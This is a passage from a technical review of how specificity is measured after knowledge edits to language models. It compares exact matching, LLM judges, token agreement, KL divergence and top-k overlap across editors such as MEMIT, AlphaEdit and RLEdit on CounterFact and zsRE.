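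The main objection to searching a text for the answer is that the text can mention the answer without giving it. Park and colleagues list several outputs from edited models that contain both the new answer and the old. One model completed a sentence about Jalil Lespert's mother tongue with "Dutch", the new answer, then added that he had a good understanding of French, the original one. If a model wrote this about a neighbour whose mother tongue should still be French, a search for "French" would count the fact as retained.

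Requiring the text to leave out the new answer would catch this case, but it also causes errors. Another edit changed Guillaume Durand's position from bishop to pope. The model wrote "pope" and then explained that the pope is the bishop of Rome. This text is consistent with the edit, but the rule counts it as a failure because it contains "bishop". The zsRE dataset also has no rival answer to exclude.

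The result also depends on how much text the tester searches. Park and colleagues put sentences related to the original answer before prompts about edited facts. MEMIT's success rate was 72.7% when they searched 50 tokens of output and 86.5% in an experiment that searched ten. A longer text gives the original answer more chances to appear. In a specificity test that requires the original answer and forbids the new one, more text makes both more likely to appear, so the score could move in either direction.

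A tester can also accept aliases, such as "MIT" for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. For CounterFact, some of these are already available, because Wikidata lists other names for many of its entries. A full-sentence reply still won't match any name on the list exactly, so the tester also has to check whether the reply contains one of them. Short aliases then cause false matches, like the "mit" in "permitted". Matching only whole words prevents this error, but some aliases are ambiguous. "IIT", for example, can mean the Illinois Institute of Technology or one of the Indian Institutes of Technology.

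*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* criticizes exact matching for being sensitive to synonyms and formatting. Accepting aliases deals with the synonyms, but formatting variants are harder to list in advance. A date such as "16 August 1975" can be written in many ways, and a model can also answer with a description that no list of names would include.

Another language model can mark the responses, as in Yang and colleagues' realistic test. The judge's instructions in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* include the question of what Barack Obama's children are called. The judge should accept the two names in reverse order, in lower case or inside a full sentence, all of which an exact match would reject.

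The same paper raises several objections to judges:

- **Cost.** Judging took an estimated 651 minutes, compared with 1.82 for an exact match. This assumes one request at a time, and the experiment actually sent 100 at once, which would bring the wait down to about seven minutes. It would not reduce the amount of computing.
- **Sensitivity to instructions.** Small changes in the judge's prompt can change its decisions.
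- **Length.** The reference answers usually have fewer than five tokens, but the judge may have to read a response of up to 512. The paper argues that this mismatch biases the judge. A shorter limit on the response would reduce the problem.
- **Surface text.** A judge sees only what the model writes, and not whether its stored knowledge has changed. This is true, but it applies equally to exact matching and containment.

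Published results give some reason to doubt that judges score consistently. For the unedited Llama on zsRE, one judge accepted about 33% of responses and another accepted 44.4%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap with samples of 2,000 and about 1,000 questions. The prompts and the selection of questions also differed, so neither judge was necessarily wrong, but a judge's score from one paper can't serve as the baseline for another.

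*The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* proposes multiple-choice questions instead. The model chooses between its original answer and the edited one, so wording no longer matters, and the test took only 0.88 minutes. The paper uses this test for edited facts, which already have both options. For unrelated questions, someone would first have to write plausible wrong answers, and the model could then pass by preferring one option regardless of the question, as it can with comparison accuracy.

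These methods all deal with wording, so they don't help with facts the model never held. Even under containment, the unedited Llama fails about 52% of the CounterFact questions and 70% of the zsRE questions. On any question it fails, an edit can replace one wrong answer with another without lowering the score, as with Mexico's vice president.

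## Does it help to use the model's own earlier answer as the reference?

A tester can catch these changes by asking the model every test question before the edit and using its answers as the answer key. For example, after the edit about Mexico's president, the small model wrongly named López Obrador as vice president too. With this answer key, that response would be marked wrong because the model gave a different name before the edit.

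The choice of reference is separate from the choice of how much of the answer has to match it. If a paper changes both at once, readers can't tell which change affected the results. The table sorts the measures by both choices.

| What has to match | Reference: dataset's answer | Reference: pre-edit model |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer | sample-level accuracy, text search, judges | exact match with the earlier response (*SUIT*) |
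| Each token | token-level accuracy | token agreement (Jeong and colleagues, Fang and colleagues) |
| Probabilities | comparison accuracy, neighbourhood magnitude, perplexity | KL divergence, top-k overlap |

The dataset column has no true distribution-level measure because a dataset supplies one answer, not a probability for every token. A tester could treat the answer as a distribution that gives the reference token y a probability of 1. But the KL divergence from this distribution to the edited model is log(1/P*(y)), which depends only on the edited model's probability of y, not on how the edit changed the probabilities of the other tokens.

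### Definitions that already use the pre-edit model

Many papers, like Wan and colleagues', define specificity relative to the pre-edit model, even if they measure it another way. Pohl and colleagues and *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) give similar definitions. *CounterMoral* (2026), which is about editing a model's moral judgments, credits the EasyEdit toolkit with a similar formula that gives a prompt 1 point if f*(x) = f(x) and 0 otherwise.

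These definitions don't specify what counts as the same output. If f(x) means the full set of probabilities, almost every edited model would score zero, because even a tiny change to the weights alters the probabilities. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) says that the probability of the original output should stay unchanged, but its formula checks only whether that output still ranks first. An edit that lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.4 violates this requirement but can still get a perfect score.

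The direction of the scale varies too. *CounterMoral* treats a higher neighbourhood score as worse, although the formula it prints rewards agreement.

### Exact match with the earlier response

*SUIT* applies the strictest of these tests to zsRE. The unedited model answers each unrelated question, and the edited model passes only if its response starts with the same ℓ tokens, where ℓ ranges from 1 to 4.

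The paper's reason for this choice is that models rarely produce zsRE's answers. For the question "What airport is China United Airlines part of?", the dataset's answer is "Beijing Nanyuan Airport", but a model may write a full sentence that names a different airport. Llama-3-8B-Instruct began 4,902 of its zsRE answers with "the", 445 with "a" and 388 with "he". Only 144 of 19,086 records remained after the experimenters removed those where the unedited model didn't produce the dataset's answers.

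They could use this filter on CounterFact, where they kept the dataset's answers but tested only facts that the unedited model had answered correctly. The dataset's answers and the model's own answers are the same for these facts, so the unedited model scores 100%. After 1,000 edits in batches of 100, Llama still answered 31.0% of them correctly with AlphaEdit and 74.2% with SUIT, the paper's own editing method.

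The next table shows the zsRE results after 1,000 edits, as the percentage of responses whose first ℓ tokens stayed the same.

| Model | Editor | ℓ = 1 | ℓ = 2 | ℓ = 3 | ℓ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | MEMIT | 30.1 | 22.9 | 21.1 | 19.2 |
| | AlphaEdit | 31.2 | 22.1 | 19.8 | 18.3 |
| | SUIT | 51.9 | 43.2 | 41.2 | 39.8 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 77.9 | 77.7 | 30.8 | 23.2 |
| | AlphaEdit | 94.4 | 94.1 | 50.5 | 41.6 |
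| | SUIT | 99.3 | 99.1 | 70.4 | 61.6 |

The score can't rise as ℓ grows, because a response that matches on four tokens also matches on three. On GPT-J, almost all of the early drop comes between the second and third tokens, probably because GPT-J begins most responses with the same two tokens, such as line breaks. A tester who checked only the first token would conclude that AlphaEdit had preserved 94% of the responses, but only 42% match on the first four.

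### Token agreement

Jeong and colleagues follow the EasyEdit toolkit and compare the two models one token at a time:

A = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/nᵢ) Σₜ 1[aᵢₜ = a*ᵢₜ]

Here aᵢₜ is the token that the pre-edit model ranks first at position t of answer i, and a*ᵢₜ is the token the post-edit model ranks first there. The tester still uses teacher forcing, with the earlier tokens taken from the dataset's answer, but now checks a*ᵢₜ against aᵢₜ instead of against that answer.

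The question about the Wave Hill walk-off shows the difference. The dataset's answer is "16 August 1975". We again assume that the unedited model ranks "23" first at the start of the answer, "August" first after "16", and "1975" first after "16 August".

| Model | Tokens ranked first | Token-level accuracy | Token agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 23, August, 1975 | 67% | 100% |
| After an edit that changes the day to 9 | 9, August, 1975 | 67% | 67% |
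| After an edit that changes the day to 16 | 16, August, 1975 | 100% | 67% |

Token-level accuracy stays the same when 23 changes to 9 and rises when 23 changes to 16. Token agreement falls by the same amount in both cases. However, the supplied tokens still make "August" and "1975" easy to predict, so both edited models still score two thirds on agreement, although they changed the only part of the date they had to work out from the question.

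Jeong and colleagues also edited Llama with a version of KLOD that had no penalty for side effects, and counted how often a prediction on an unedited fact changed to a token from the edit's new answer.

| Dataset | Predictions that changed | Flips to the new answer | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 97.98% | 18.95% | 79.03% |
| zsRE | 49.07% | 0.09% | 48.97% |

Fewer than one in five changes on CounterFact, and about one in 500 on zsRE, were switches to the new answer. Comparison accuracy measures a shift from the original answer towards the new one, so it could miss many of the other changes. These counts don't show how many of the other changes were harmful, since a switch from "Ankara" to "the" counts the same as a switch from "Ankara" to "Istanbul".

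### KL divergence

Token agreement ignores any change that leaves the same token on top. KL divergence compares the full distributions for the next token:

KL = Σ_w P(w) log(P(w) / P*(w))

P is the pre-edit distribution, P* is the post-edit distribution, and the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The pre-edit probability weights each term, so tokens that were likely before the edit matter most.

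Suppose the unedited model is asked where a club has its headquarters and gives "Ankara" a probability of 0.60 and "Istanbul" 0.30. The other tokens share the remaining 0.10, and their probabilities don't change after the edit.

| Post-edit "Ankara" | Post-edit "Istanbul" | Ranked first | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | Ankara | 0.02 |
| 0.46 | 0.44 | Ankara | 0.04 |
| 0.44 | 0.46 | Istanbul | 0.06 |
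| 0.30 | 0.60 | Istanbul | 0.21 |

Between the second and third rows, token agreement at this position drops from 100% to 0%, although the probabilities barely change. KL divergence rises only slightly between those rows and much more in the last row, where the probabilities change more.

KL divergence has no upper limit, so a single value is hard to interpret. It is the average of log(P/P*) over tokens drawn from the original model. A value of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, therefore means that the edited model gives those tokens half their original probability on average (geometric mean).

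The value also depends on where the tester measures it. Liu and colleagues measure it only at the last token of the question, where the model predicts the first token of its response. Jeong and colleagues measure it throughout the text and report separate averages for the prompt and the answer. In "Where does Mike work? Illinois Institute", for example, the prediction of "Mike" counts toward the prompt average and the prediction of "Illinois" toward the answer average. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama with LocFT-BF, the prompt average for unedited facts was 2.5 and the answer average was 10.1.

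### Top-k overlap

Liu and colleagues call KL divergence a baseline and add a measure on a percentage scale. Let Sₖ be the set of the k most probable next tokens before the edit and S*ₖ the same set after it. Then

top-k overlap = |Sₖ ∩ S*ₖ| / k

where the numerator is the number of tokens in both sets. Here is an invented example with k = 5:

| Rank | Pre-edit | Post-edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ankara | Istanbul |
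| 2 | Istanbul | Ankara |
| 3 | Turkey | the |
| 4 | the | Glasgow |
| 5 | Izmir | Turkey |

Four of the five tokens are in both columns, so the overlap is 80%. Only "Izmir" has dropped out, and "Glasgow" has replaced it.

With k = 1, the measure checks whether the top token is the same, so it matches the *SUIT* test with ℓ = 1 if the models decode greedily. With a larger k, a question can score any multiple of 1/k. A larger k doesn't make the test consistently harder or easier, although Liu and colleagues describe k as a way to adjust its difficulty. In the example, the overlap is 0% for k = 1, 100% for k = 2, 67% for k = 3, 75% for k = 4 and 80% for k = 5. In their experiments with MEMIT on Llama, raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the average from 76.8% to 73.8% on MCF but raised it from 43.6% to 70.3% on zsRE.

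Top-k overlap ignores the order and probabilities of the tokens within the top k. Suppose the unedited model gives "Ankara" a probability of 0.90 and "Glasgow" 0.02, and an edit swaps these two values. If both tokens are in the top five, the top-5 overlap is still 100%, although the model now answers "Glasgow". The KL divergence is about 3.3, and the top-1 overlap is 0. The overlap can also fall when the probabilities have barely changed, because tokens near the bottom of the top ten may have tiny probabilities and change places with tokens just outside it. Reporting several values of k makes both errors easier to spot.

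*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), which presents another editing method, already uses both measures. It reports KL divergence and the overlap for k = 1, 5 and 10 alongside the usual specificity score, using 200 edits from each dataset.

### CounterFact+ and questions that mention the edit

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* introduced KL divergence as a specificity score in 2023, along with CounterFact+, a harder version of CounterFact. Mitchell and colleagues had used KL divergence two years earlier to train MEND.

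The paper describes a side effect that ordinary neighbourhood prompts do not reveal. After an edit that changes the Louvre's location to Rome, a model may complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome" if the text has just mentioned the Louvre. The edit can also make related words such as "Vatican" more probable, which comparison accuracy does not measure because it compares only the probabilities of "Paris" and "Rome".

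CounterFact+ therefore puts the edited statement in front of each neighbourhood prompt. If the edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the test prompt becomes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English. The native language of Montesquieu is". The model should still answer "French".

The table shows results for GPT-J after single edits. FT-L is fine-tuning restricted to one layer, with a limit on how far the weights can move. The KL values are in millionths.

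| GPT-J | Comparison accuracy, CounterFact | Comparison accuracy, CounterFact+ | KL, CounterFact | KL, CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 83% | 63% | 0 | 0 |
| FT-L | 79% | 54% | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| ROME | 79% | 33% | 3.5 | 18 |
| MEMIT | 82% | 40% | 0.92 | 9.9 |

MEMIT scores best of the three editors on CounterFact, and FT-L scores best on CounterFact+. The unedited model also scores 20 points lower on CounterFact+ than on CounterFact, possibly because models tend to repeat words that have just appeared, so editing doesn't cause all of the drop. It is fairer to compare each edited model with the unedited model on the same prompts. The gap between them grows from 4 points on CounterFact to 30 on CounterFact+ for ROME, from 1 to 23 for MEMIT, and only from 4 to 9 for FT-L.

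KL divergence makes this adjustment automatically, because both models receive the same extra sentence and the unedited model's divergence from itself is zero.

The KL values are far smaller than those in later papers, which often range from about 0.01 to 10. The published formula sums over the vocabulary, but the numbers would make more sense if the program had averaged over it. GPT-J's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, and multiplying ROME's value of 0.000018 by 50,000 gives 0.9, which is typical of later work. Without confirmation from the code, direct comparisons between these figures and newer ones are unreliable.

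### Why the edited subject causes trouble

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, extended this test to larger models and added a second type of question, about a different property of the edited subject. For example, after an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York, they test the prompt "The color of Eiffel Tower is". They edited one fact at a time from a set of 1,683 and measured comparison accuracy using the dataset's answers.

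| Model | Editor | Ordinary neighbours | Neighbours after the edited statement | Other properties of the edited subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | none | 82.4% | 62.0% | 79.7% |
| | ROME | 80.3% | 30.4% | 11.9% |
| | MEMIT | 81.4% | 38.0% | 25.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | none | 87.2% | 64.3% | 92.7% |
| | ROME | 82.2% | 52.2% | 29.4% |
| | MEMIT | 82.5% | 30.6% | 17.4% |

With ROME, GPT-J loses only about two points on ordinary neighbours but 68 points on other properties of the edited subject. After the edit, it usually ranks "New York" above the dataset's answer, even when the prompt asks for a colour. The reference is still the dataset's answer, so the new questions alone expose this damage.

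Wang and colleagues traced the failures to attention, the part of a model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next prediction. In the edited model, some attention components gave too much weight to the edited subject. Larger changes in attention tended to accompany a higher probability of the edit's new answer, with correlations of 0.49 for questions about neighbours asked after the edited statement and 0.62 for questions about other properties. When they restored the original attention weights in ten consecutive layers, the correct answers became more probable and the edit's new answers less probable on both types of question. The failures are therefore unlikely to come only from the wording of the prompts.

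### Questions without a right answer

Using the model's pre-edit answer as the reference also allows tests on inputs that have no known right answer. In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add random noise to the embeddings of a prompt about an edited fact, which are the vectors that represent its tokens at the model's input. They add the noise to the subject, the relation or the whole prompt. The noisy embeddings don't correspond to a sentence anyone could write, so no dataset could supply an answer.

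They feed the same noisy input to both models and compare the internal vectors at the last token by cosine similarity, scaled so that 100 means the vectors point in the same direction. They made 6,000 noisy inputs from 2,000 CounterFact prompts, and ran the same comparison on 5,000 ordinary prompts open-ended enough to have no single right answer.

After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, Llama 3 scored 32.8% on zsRE's unrelated questions, slightly above the unedited model's 32.0%. But its similarity to the unedited model was 83.3 on the noisy inputs and 74.0 on the open-ended prompts, which shows a real change inside the model that the usual score did not reflect.

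It is hard to tell how much that change matters. After 1,000 edits with ROME, the same model scored only 0.2% on zsRE, but its similarity on the noisy inputs was still 52.1. A model that hardly works can therefore have a similarity of about 50, so these numbers are not percentages of knowledge retained. Also, if the noise is weak, the input may still amount to the edited question. A successful edit should change the response to that question, but the test would penalise it for doing so.

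### What the new reference fixes and what it leaves

If the pre-edit model's answers are the reference, the unedited model scores 100% by construction, as long as decoding is greedy. With random sampling, two runs of the same model could disagree. Facts that the model never held no longer count as damage, and an edit can't raise the score above its starting point. The 2,000 MEMIT edits that raised Llama's strict zsRE score lowered its top-1 overlap with the unedited model to 46.0%.

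Even when the reference is the model's own earlier answer, a change in wording can be counted as a lost fact. If a model wrote "The club is based in Ankara" before the edit and writes only "Ankara" afterward, it has kept the fact but fails an exact match. Its most probable first token has also changed, so the top-1 overlap is 0 and the KL divergence may be large. This probably happens often on zsRE, where the edits encourage short answers.

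Two results for AlphaEdit on Llama fit this explanation. In the *SUIT* experiment, only 31.2% of the responses to unrelated questions kept their first token after editing. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, the share of responses that the judge accepted fell by only about two percentage points after editing. The two experiments used different prompts and edits, and newly accepted responses may have offset some newly rejected ones in the judge's totals. Still, many of the responses that changed probably gave the same answer as before.

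A corrected error also counts as a loss, like the change from "23" to "16" in the Wave Hill example. This follows from the definition of specificity, but it affects much of the score, because the unedited Llama disagreed with the dataset on roughly two thirds of zsRE questions. On those questions, a pre-edit score depends on whether the model repeats answers that are probably wrong. Testing only facts that the model got right, as *SUIT* does on CounterFact, avoids this, but those facts may be unusually resistant to change.

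Measures taken at the last token of the question are also limited because they compare only the start of the response, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If a model changes its answer from "University of Chicago" to "University of Michigan", the first token stays the same even though the answer is different. GPT-J's results in the *SUIT* experiment suggest that these measures can miss a lot of change this way.

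A tester could cover the whole response by having the unedited model write it, supplying its tokens to both models, and adding up the KL divergence at every position. If y is a response sampled from the unedited model, the average of this sum is exactly the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over complete responses:

KL(full responses) = E_y [ Σₜ KL(P(· | q, y₁...yₜ₋₁) ‖ P*(· | q, y₁...yₜ₋₁)) ]

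E_y is the average over such responses. This sum would include the change at "Chicago", and easy tokens such as "of" would add almost nothing to it instead of raising the score. Looking at each position separately would also help the tester distinguish a change in wording from a lost fact. A model that now tends to give shorter answers would differ from the original at "The", but given "The club is based in", it would still predict "Ankara" if it had kept the fact.

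## Do the scores fall when the model's behaviour changes?

One test is to lower λ, the weight of MEMIT's penalty on side effects. A good specificity score should fall as the edited model differs more from the original.

Liu and colleagues ran this experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GPT-2 XL and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 2,000 edits from MCF and 2,000 from zsRE. They lowered λ from 1.5 million to 150, by a factor of ten at a time, which gave five edited versions of each model per dataset. They made all 2,000 edits at once because editing in sequence would have made it hard to attribute the drift to λ alone. In a sequence, each edit changes the vectors that the next edit's penalty depends on.

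The table gives their results for Llama on MCF. Top-1 overlap is the share of prompts that keep their most probable next token.

| λ | Sample-level | Comparison | Top-1 overlap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 21.3% | 89.3% | 100% | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% | 0.015 |
| 150,000 | 23.8% | 89.2% | 86.5% | 0.127 |
| 15,000 | 23.4% | 87.7% | 76.8% | 0.431 |
| 1,500 | 23.1% | 87.2% | 74.3% | 0.539 |
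| 150 | 23.0% | 87.1% | 74.1% | 0.552 |

From the strongest penalty to the weakest, the most probable token changes on another 21.3% of prompts, but comparison accuracy falls by only 2.6 points. Sample-level accuracy stays between 22.2% and 23.8%, and every edited version scores higher than the unedited model.

On zsRE, where token-level accuracy takes the place of comparison accuracy, both of the usual scores go up:

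| λ | Sample-level | Token-level | Top-1 overlap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 0.2% | 38.5% | 100% | 0 |
| 1,500,000 | 0.6% | 39.4% | 82.6% | 0.046 |
| 150,000 | 3.6% | 42.2% | 56.0% | 0.448 |
| 15,000 | 5.2% | 43.4% | 43.6% | 0.659 |
| 1,500 | 4.6% | 43.1% | 38.4% | 0.761 |
| 150 | 4.8% | 42.9% | 29.4% | 1.032 |

Someone choosing λ by token-level accuracy would pick 15,000 over 1.5 million, even though the first token changes on more than three times as many questions at 15,000.

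### The direction of the correlations

Liu and colleagues use Kendall's τ to measure how closely each score follows the drift, which they define as the average size of the change in the edited layers' responses. Kendall's τ compares two rankings, here of the unedited model and its five edited versions, which make 15 pairs. A pair counts as +1 if it is in the same order in both rankings and −1 if it is in opposite orders, and τ is the average over all pairs, with an adjustment for ties.

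For example, the token-level scores on zsRE, in order of increasing drift, are 38.5, 39.4, 42.2, 43.4, 43.1 and 42.9. In 12 of the 15 pairs of models, the one that drifted further has the higher score, and in the other three it has the lower score. So τ = (12 − 3)/15 = 0.60.

The paper prints absolute values of τ, which hide the direction of the correlation. Token-level accuracy tends to improve as the model drifts, but a reader could take its printed value of 0.60 to mean that it measures specificity fairly well. The signs can be recovered from the published scores. In the next table, a perfect specificity score would have a τ of −1.

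| Score | Dataset | Llama | GPT-2 XL | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample-level | zsRE | +0.73 | +0.70 | +0.33 |
| Token-level | zsRE | +0.60 | +0.07 | −0.20 |
| Sample-level | MCF | +0.20 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| Comparison | MCF | −0.87 | −0.97 | −1.00 |
| Top-1 overlap | both | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

Neither of the usual zsRE scores works as a measure of drift on any of the three models. Sample-level accuracy on MCF works well only on Qwen.

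Comparison accuracy correlates strongly with the penalty on every model, although Liu and colleagues write that scores like this one, based on the dataset's answers, correlate weakly with it. On Llama, the only pair out of order is the unedited model (89.3%) and its most lightly edited version (89.7%). Among the five edited versions, comparison accuracy falls at every step on all three models.

This is consistent with an older experiment by Meng and colleagues (2022), in which specificity rose steadily with λ. They almost certainly measured specificity as comparison accuracy, since they also reported fluency, which they did not measure on zsRE.

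The complaint that comparison accuracy has a narrow range is better supported, but how well it holds depends on the model. The highest and lowest scores are 2.6 points apart on Llama, 9.4 on GPT-2 XL and 17.3 on Qwen. Over the five edited versions, comparison accuracy varies about an eighth as much as top-1 overlap on Llama, a quarter as much on GPT-2 XL and almost half as much on Qwen.

A score can also have a wide range and still be a poor measure, although Liu and colleagues treat a wide range as a sign of sensitivity. Token-level accuracy on zsRE has the widest range of the usual scores on Qwen, at 22.6 points. But it rises from 38.6% to 46.5% as the penalty loosens, then drops to 23.9%. During that drop, at a λ of 1,500, it is 39.1%. A tester who saw only that number would conclude that the edits had done no harm, but only 5.6% of the questions kept their most probable first token.

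### Why would accuracy rise?

The most likely explanation is that zsRE edits teach the model to follow a question with a short answer, as suggested earlier for the strict score. Nobody seems to have tested this inference directly, but several results fit it.

Such an effect could be large, because the unedited Llama gave the dataset's answer to roughly 660 of the 2,000 zsRE questions but almost never in the reference wording. Starting with the answer would also raise token-level accuracy, because the model would more often rank the reference answer's first token highest.

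The gains are also much smaller on MCF, where the prompts are unfinished sentences, which already encourage a bare answer. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, which appears to have prompted the model for short answers, AlphaEdit lowered Llama's exact-match score on unrelated questions from 16.2% to 12.4%. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, the same editor raised it from 0.2% to 6.8%. The experiments differed in other ways too, but we would expect this pattern if the gain comes from answer format.

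Two effects could then explain the rise and fall on Qwen. A looser penalty would first raise scores by letting the new format spread to unrelated questions, but the loss of knowledge would later outweigh that gain.

Another possibility is that the edits make certain kinds of answer, such as names and years, more probable whatever the question. A tester could tell the two possibilities apart by showing the unedited model a few sample questions with short answers before each test question. If its scores rose by about as much as they do after editing, format would be enough to explain the rise.

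### Ten editors on zsRE

Liu and colleagues then compared ten editors on Llama, again with 2,000 edits at once. All except WISE and RLEdit are either MEMIT itself or build on the same approach. Efficacy here is the success rate on the edited facts.

| Editor | Efficacy | Sample-level | Token-level | Top-1 overlap | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited | 38.1% | 0.2% | 38.6% | 100% | 0 |
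| AdaEdit | 92.7% | 10.0% | 48.0% | 13.8% | 2.19 |
| PMET | 93.2% | 9.9% | 47.8% | 13.1% | 2.29 |
| AlphaEdit | 90.8% | 6.8% | 45.3% | 32.6% | 0.92 |
| NAMET | 92.5% | 5.6% | 43.7% | 44.1% | 0.61 |
| MEMIT | 92.3% | 5.1% | 43.3% | 46.0% | 0.59 |
| PRUNE | 92.5% | 5.2% | 43.3% | 46.2% | 0.59 |
| RECT | 91.8% | 5.1% | 43.3% | 46.6% | 0.58 |
| EMMET | 97.0% | 4.3% | 42.7% | 42.7% | 0.69 |
| WISE | 40.6% | 0.1% | 39.3% | 53.1% | 1.75 |
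| RLEdit | 71.0% | 5.0% | 36.7% | 1.65% | 3.51 |

AdaEdit has the highest token-level score, more than nine points above the unedited model's, but it changed the most probable first token on 86% of the questions. It would look like one of the best of the ten editors in a results table that gave only efficacy and token-level accuracy.

The ten editors make 45 pairs, and the two editors' token-level scores differ in 42 of them. In 28 of those 42 pairs, the editor with the higher token-level score has the lower top-1 overlap. Excluding RLEdit leaves 33 pairs with differing scores, and the same is true of 28 of them.

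AlphaEdit drops MEMIT's penalty and instead restricts the weight changes to directions that should not affect the edited layer's response to a sample of other text, though this protection is only approximate in practice. AlphaEdit scores two points higher than MEMIT on token-level accuracy, but its overlap is 13 points lower and its KL divergence is about 50% higher.

RLEdit left the first token the same on fewer than one question in 50. Its token-level score is the lowest, but it is only 1.9 points below the unedited model's, a loss that would normally be taken for very mild damage.

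These numbers are a poor guide to RLEdit's quality, because Li and colleagues designed it for long sequences of small edits. In their zsRE test, they made 8,000 edits to Llama-3-8B in 400 batches of 20. RLEdit reached 89.4% efficacy and 44.8% specificity, compared with 86.8% and 29.1% for AlphaEdit. Its training did not prepare it for 2,000 edits in a single batch. The result is still a useful test of the score, which should have dropped sharply for a model that had changed this much, whatever the reason.

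RLEdit's results also show that a changed first token doesn't always mean the model has lost the fact. The edited model gave the exact reference answer to 5.0% of the questions but kept its original first token on only 1.65%. So on at least 3.35% of the questions, about 67, the model changed its first token and gave the exact reference answer.

WISE ranks first on top-1 overlap but only seventh on KL divergence, so even measures that compare the edited and unedited models directly can rank the same editor differently. Both results would follow if WISE sent about half the questions to the original weights, leaving those responses unchanged, and the other half to its added memory, changing those responses a great deal. Its overlap is also high partly because it edited so little. Its efficacy was only 2.5 points above the unedited model's, and an editor that changed nothing would have perfect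 overlap.

### The same editors on MCF

Comparison accuracy again holds up better. On Llama, it puts nine of the ten editors in the same order as top-1 overlap does, apart from ties:

| Editor | Comparison | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| RECT | 87.9% | 76.9% |
| PRUNE | 87.8% | 76.8% |
| MEMIT | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| NAMET | 87.7% | 76.8% |
| EMMET | 87.3% | 74.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 87.2% | 71.2% |
| AdaEdit | 84.1% | 62.4% |
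| PMET | 83.9% | 61.2% |
| WISE | 83.4% | 97.7% |
| RLEdit | 49.2% | 2.57% |

Among the highest-scoring methods, AlphaEdit trails MEMIT by only half a point on comparison accuracy but by 5.6 points on overlap, so a tester with a modest sample would probably notice only the overlap gap.

WISE is the exception, as it kept the top token on almost every prompt but lost about six points of comparison accuracy. Its router may be responsible. Top-1 overlap uses the prompt alone, while the comparison test appends an answer to it. The rival answer is the new answer from one of the edits, so the text containing it looks more like an edit and the router may send it to the memory.

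RLEdit's comparison accuracy on MCF is 49.2%, about what random guessing would give. Comparison accuracy therefore shows a collapse that token-level accuracy on zsRE barely shows.

### Severe damage

The usual scores fall when editing damages a model badly enough. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* reports specificity for Llama 3 after 2,000 sequential edits. The next table compares these figures with those for 2,000 simultaneous edits. The comparison assumes that both papers used the usual score for each dataset.

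| Editor | CounterFact or MCF, at once | CounterFact, in sequence | zsRE, at once | zsRE, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 87.7% | 47.4% | 43.3% | 17.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 87.2% | 65.6% | 45.3% | 31.1% |

The sequential experiment also edited extra facts around each request, so the order of the edits may not be the only cause of the drop. Still, the results show that comparison accuracy can change by 40 points on Llama. It varied by only 2.6 points in the λ experiment partly because the damage there was fairly mild.

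The two editors also differ clearly on both scores in the sequential test. In the simultaneous test, they were only half a point apart on MCF and two points apart on zsRE. MEMIT's fall to 17.2% on zsRE suggests that token-level accuracy can detect severe damage once the losses outweigh any gains from a new answer format.

Comparison accuracy can be 50% even when a model has lost everything the test measures, whereas a ruined model's token-level accuracy can be close to zero. After 10,000 CounterFact edits with ROME, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one on 50.2% of the edit prompts, and the old answer a higher probability than the new one on 50.2% of the neighbourhood prompts. Both figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing.

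### Is λ a fair yardstick?

λ controls the model's behaviour only indirectly, because the penalty applies to a sample of Wikipedia text and not to the test questions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the penalty does not fully determine specificity, though they expect the two to go together.

The yardstick also favours the measures the paper recommends. The penalty limits change inside the model, while KL divergence and top-k overlap measure change in its output, and it would be surprising if the two kinds of change did not rise and fall together. Accuracy measures whether answers are right, so a model can change a lot while its accuracy stays the same. The experiment shows that accuracy is a poor measure of change, but it can't show how much of the change was harmful. A tester could find out by taking the facts the unedited model held and having a judge check how many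 were lost at each value of λ, but nobody seems to have done this.

Drift does not rise steadily on every measure as the penalty is loosened. On Qwen with zsRE edits, loosening the penalty from 1,500 to 150 raised the average change in the earliest edited layer from 64 to 397 but lowered it in the last from 92 to 58. KL divergence fell slightly at the same step, from 5.02 to 4.76, so its τ on this dataset is only 0.73. Top-1 overlap kept falling and has a perfect τ.

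Each τ also rests on six points. If the six scores came in random order, these values would still occur fairly often:

| Size of τ, in either direction | Chance of a value at least this large |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 14% |
| 0.73 | 6% |
| 0.87 | 2% |
| 1.00 | 0.3% |

The correlations of 0.60 and 0.73 for Llama on zsRE are therefore weak evidence of a steady upward trend. The size of the rise is stronger evidence, because a gain of almost five points in token-level accuracy across 2,000 questions is well beyond sampling noise.

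One of the six points, the unedited model, favours the recommended measures. It has no drift, and its overlap with itself is 100% by definition, so top-k overlap and KL divergence were certain to get its five pairs with the edited versions right. Comparison accuracy had no such guarantee, and its only error on Llama involves the unedited model.

### Other signs of change

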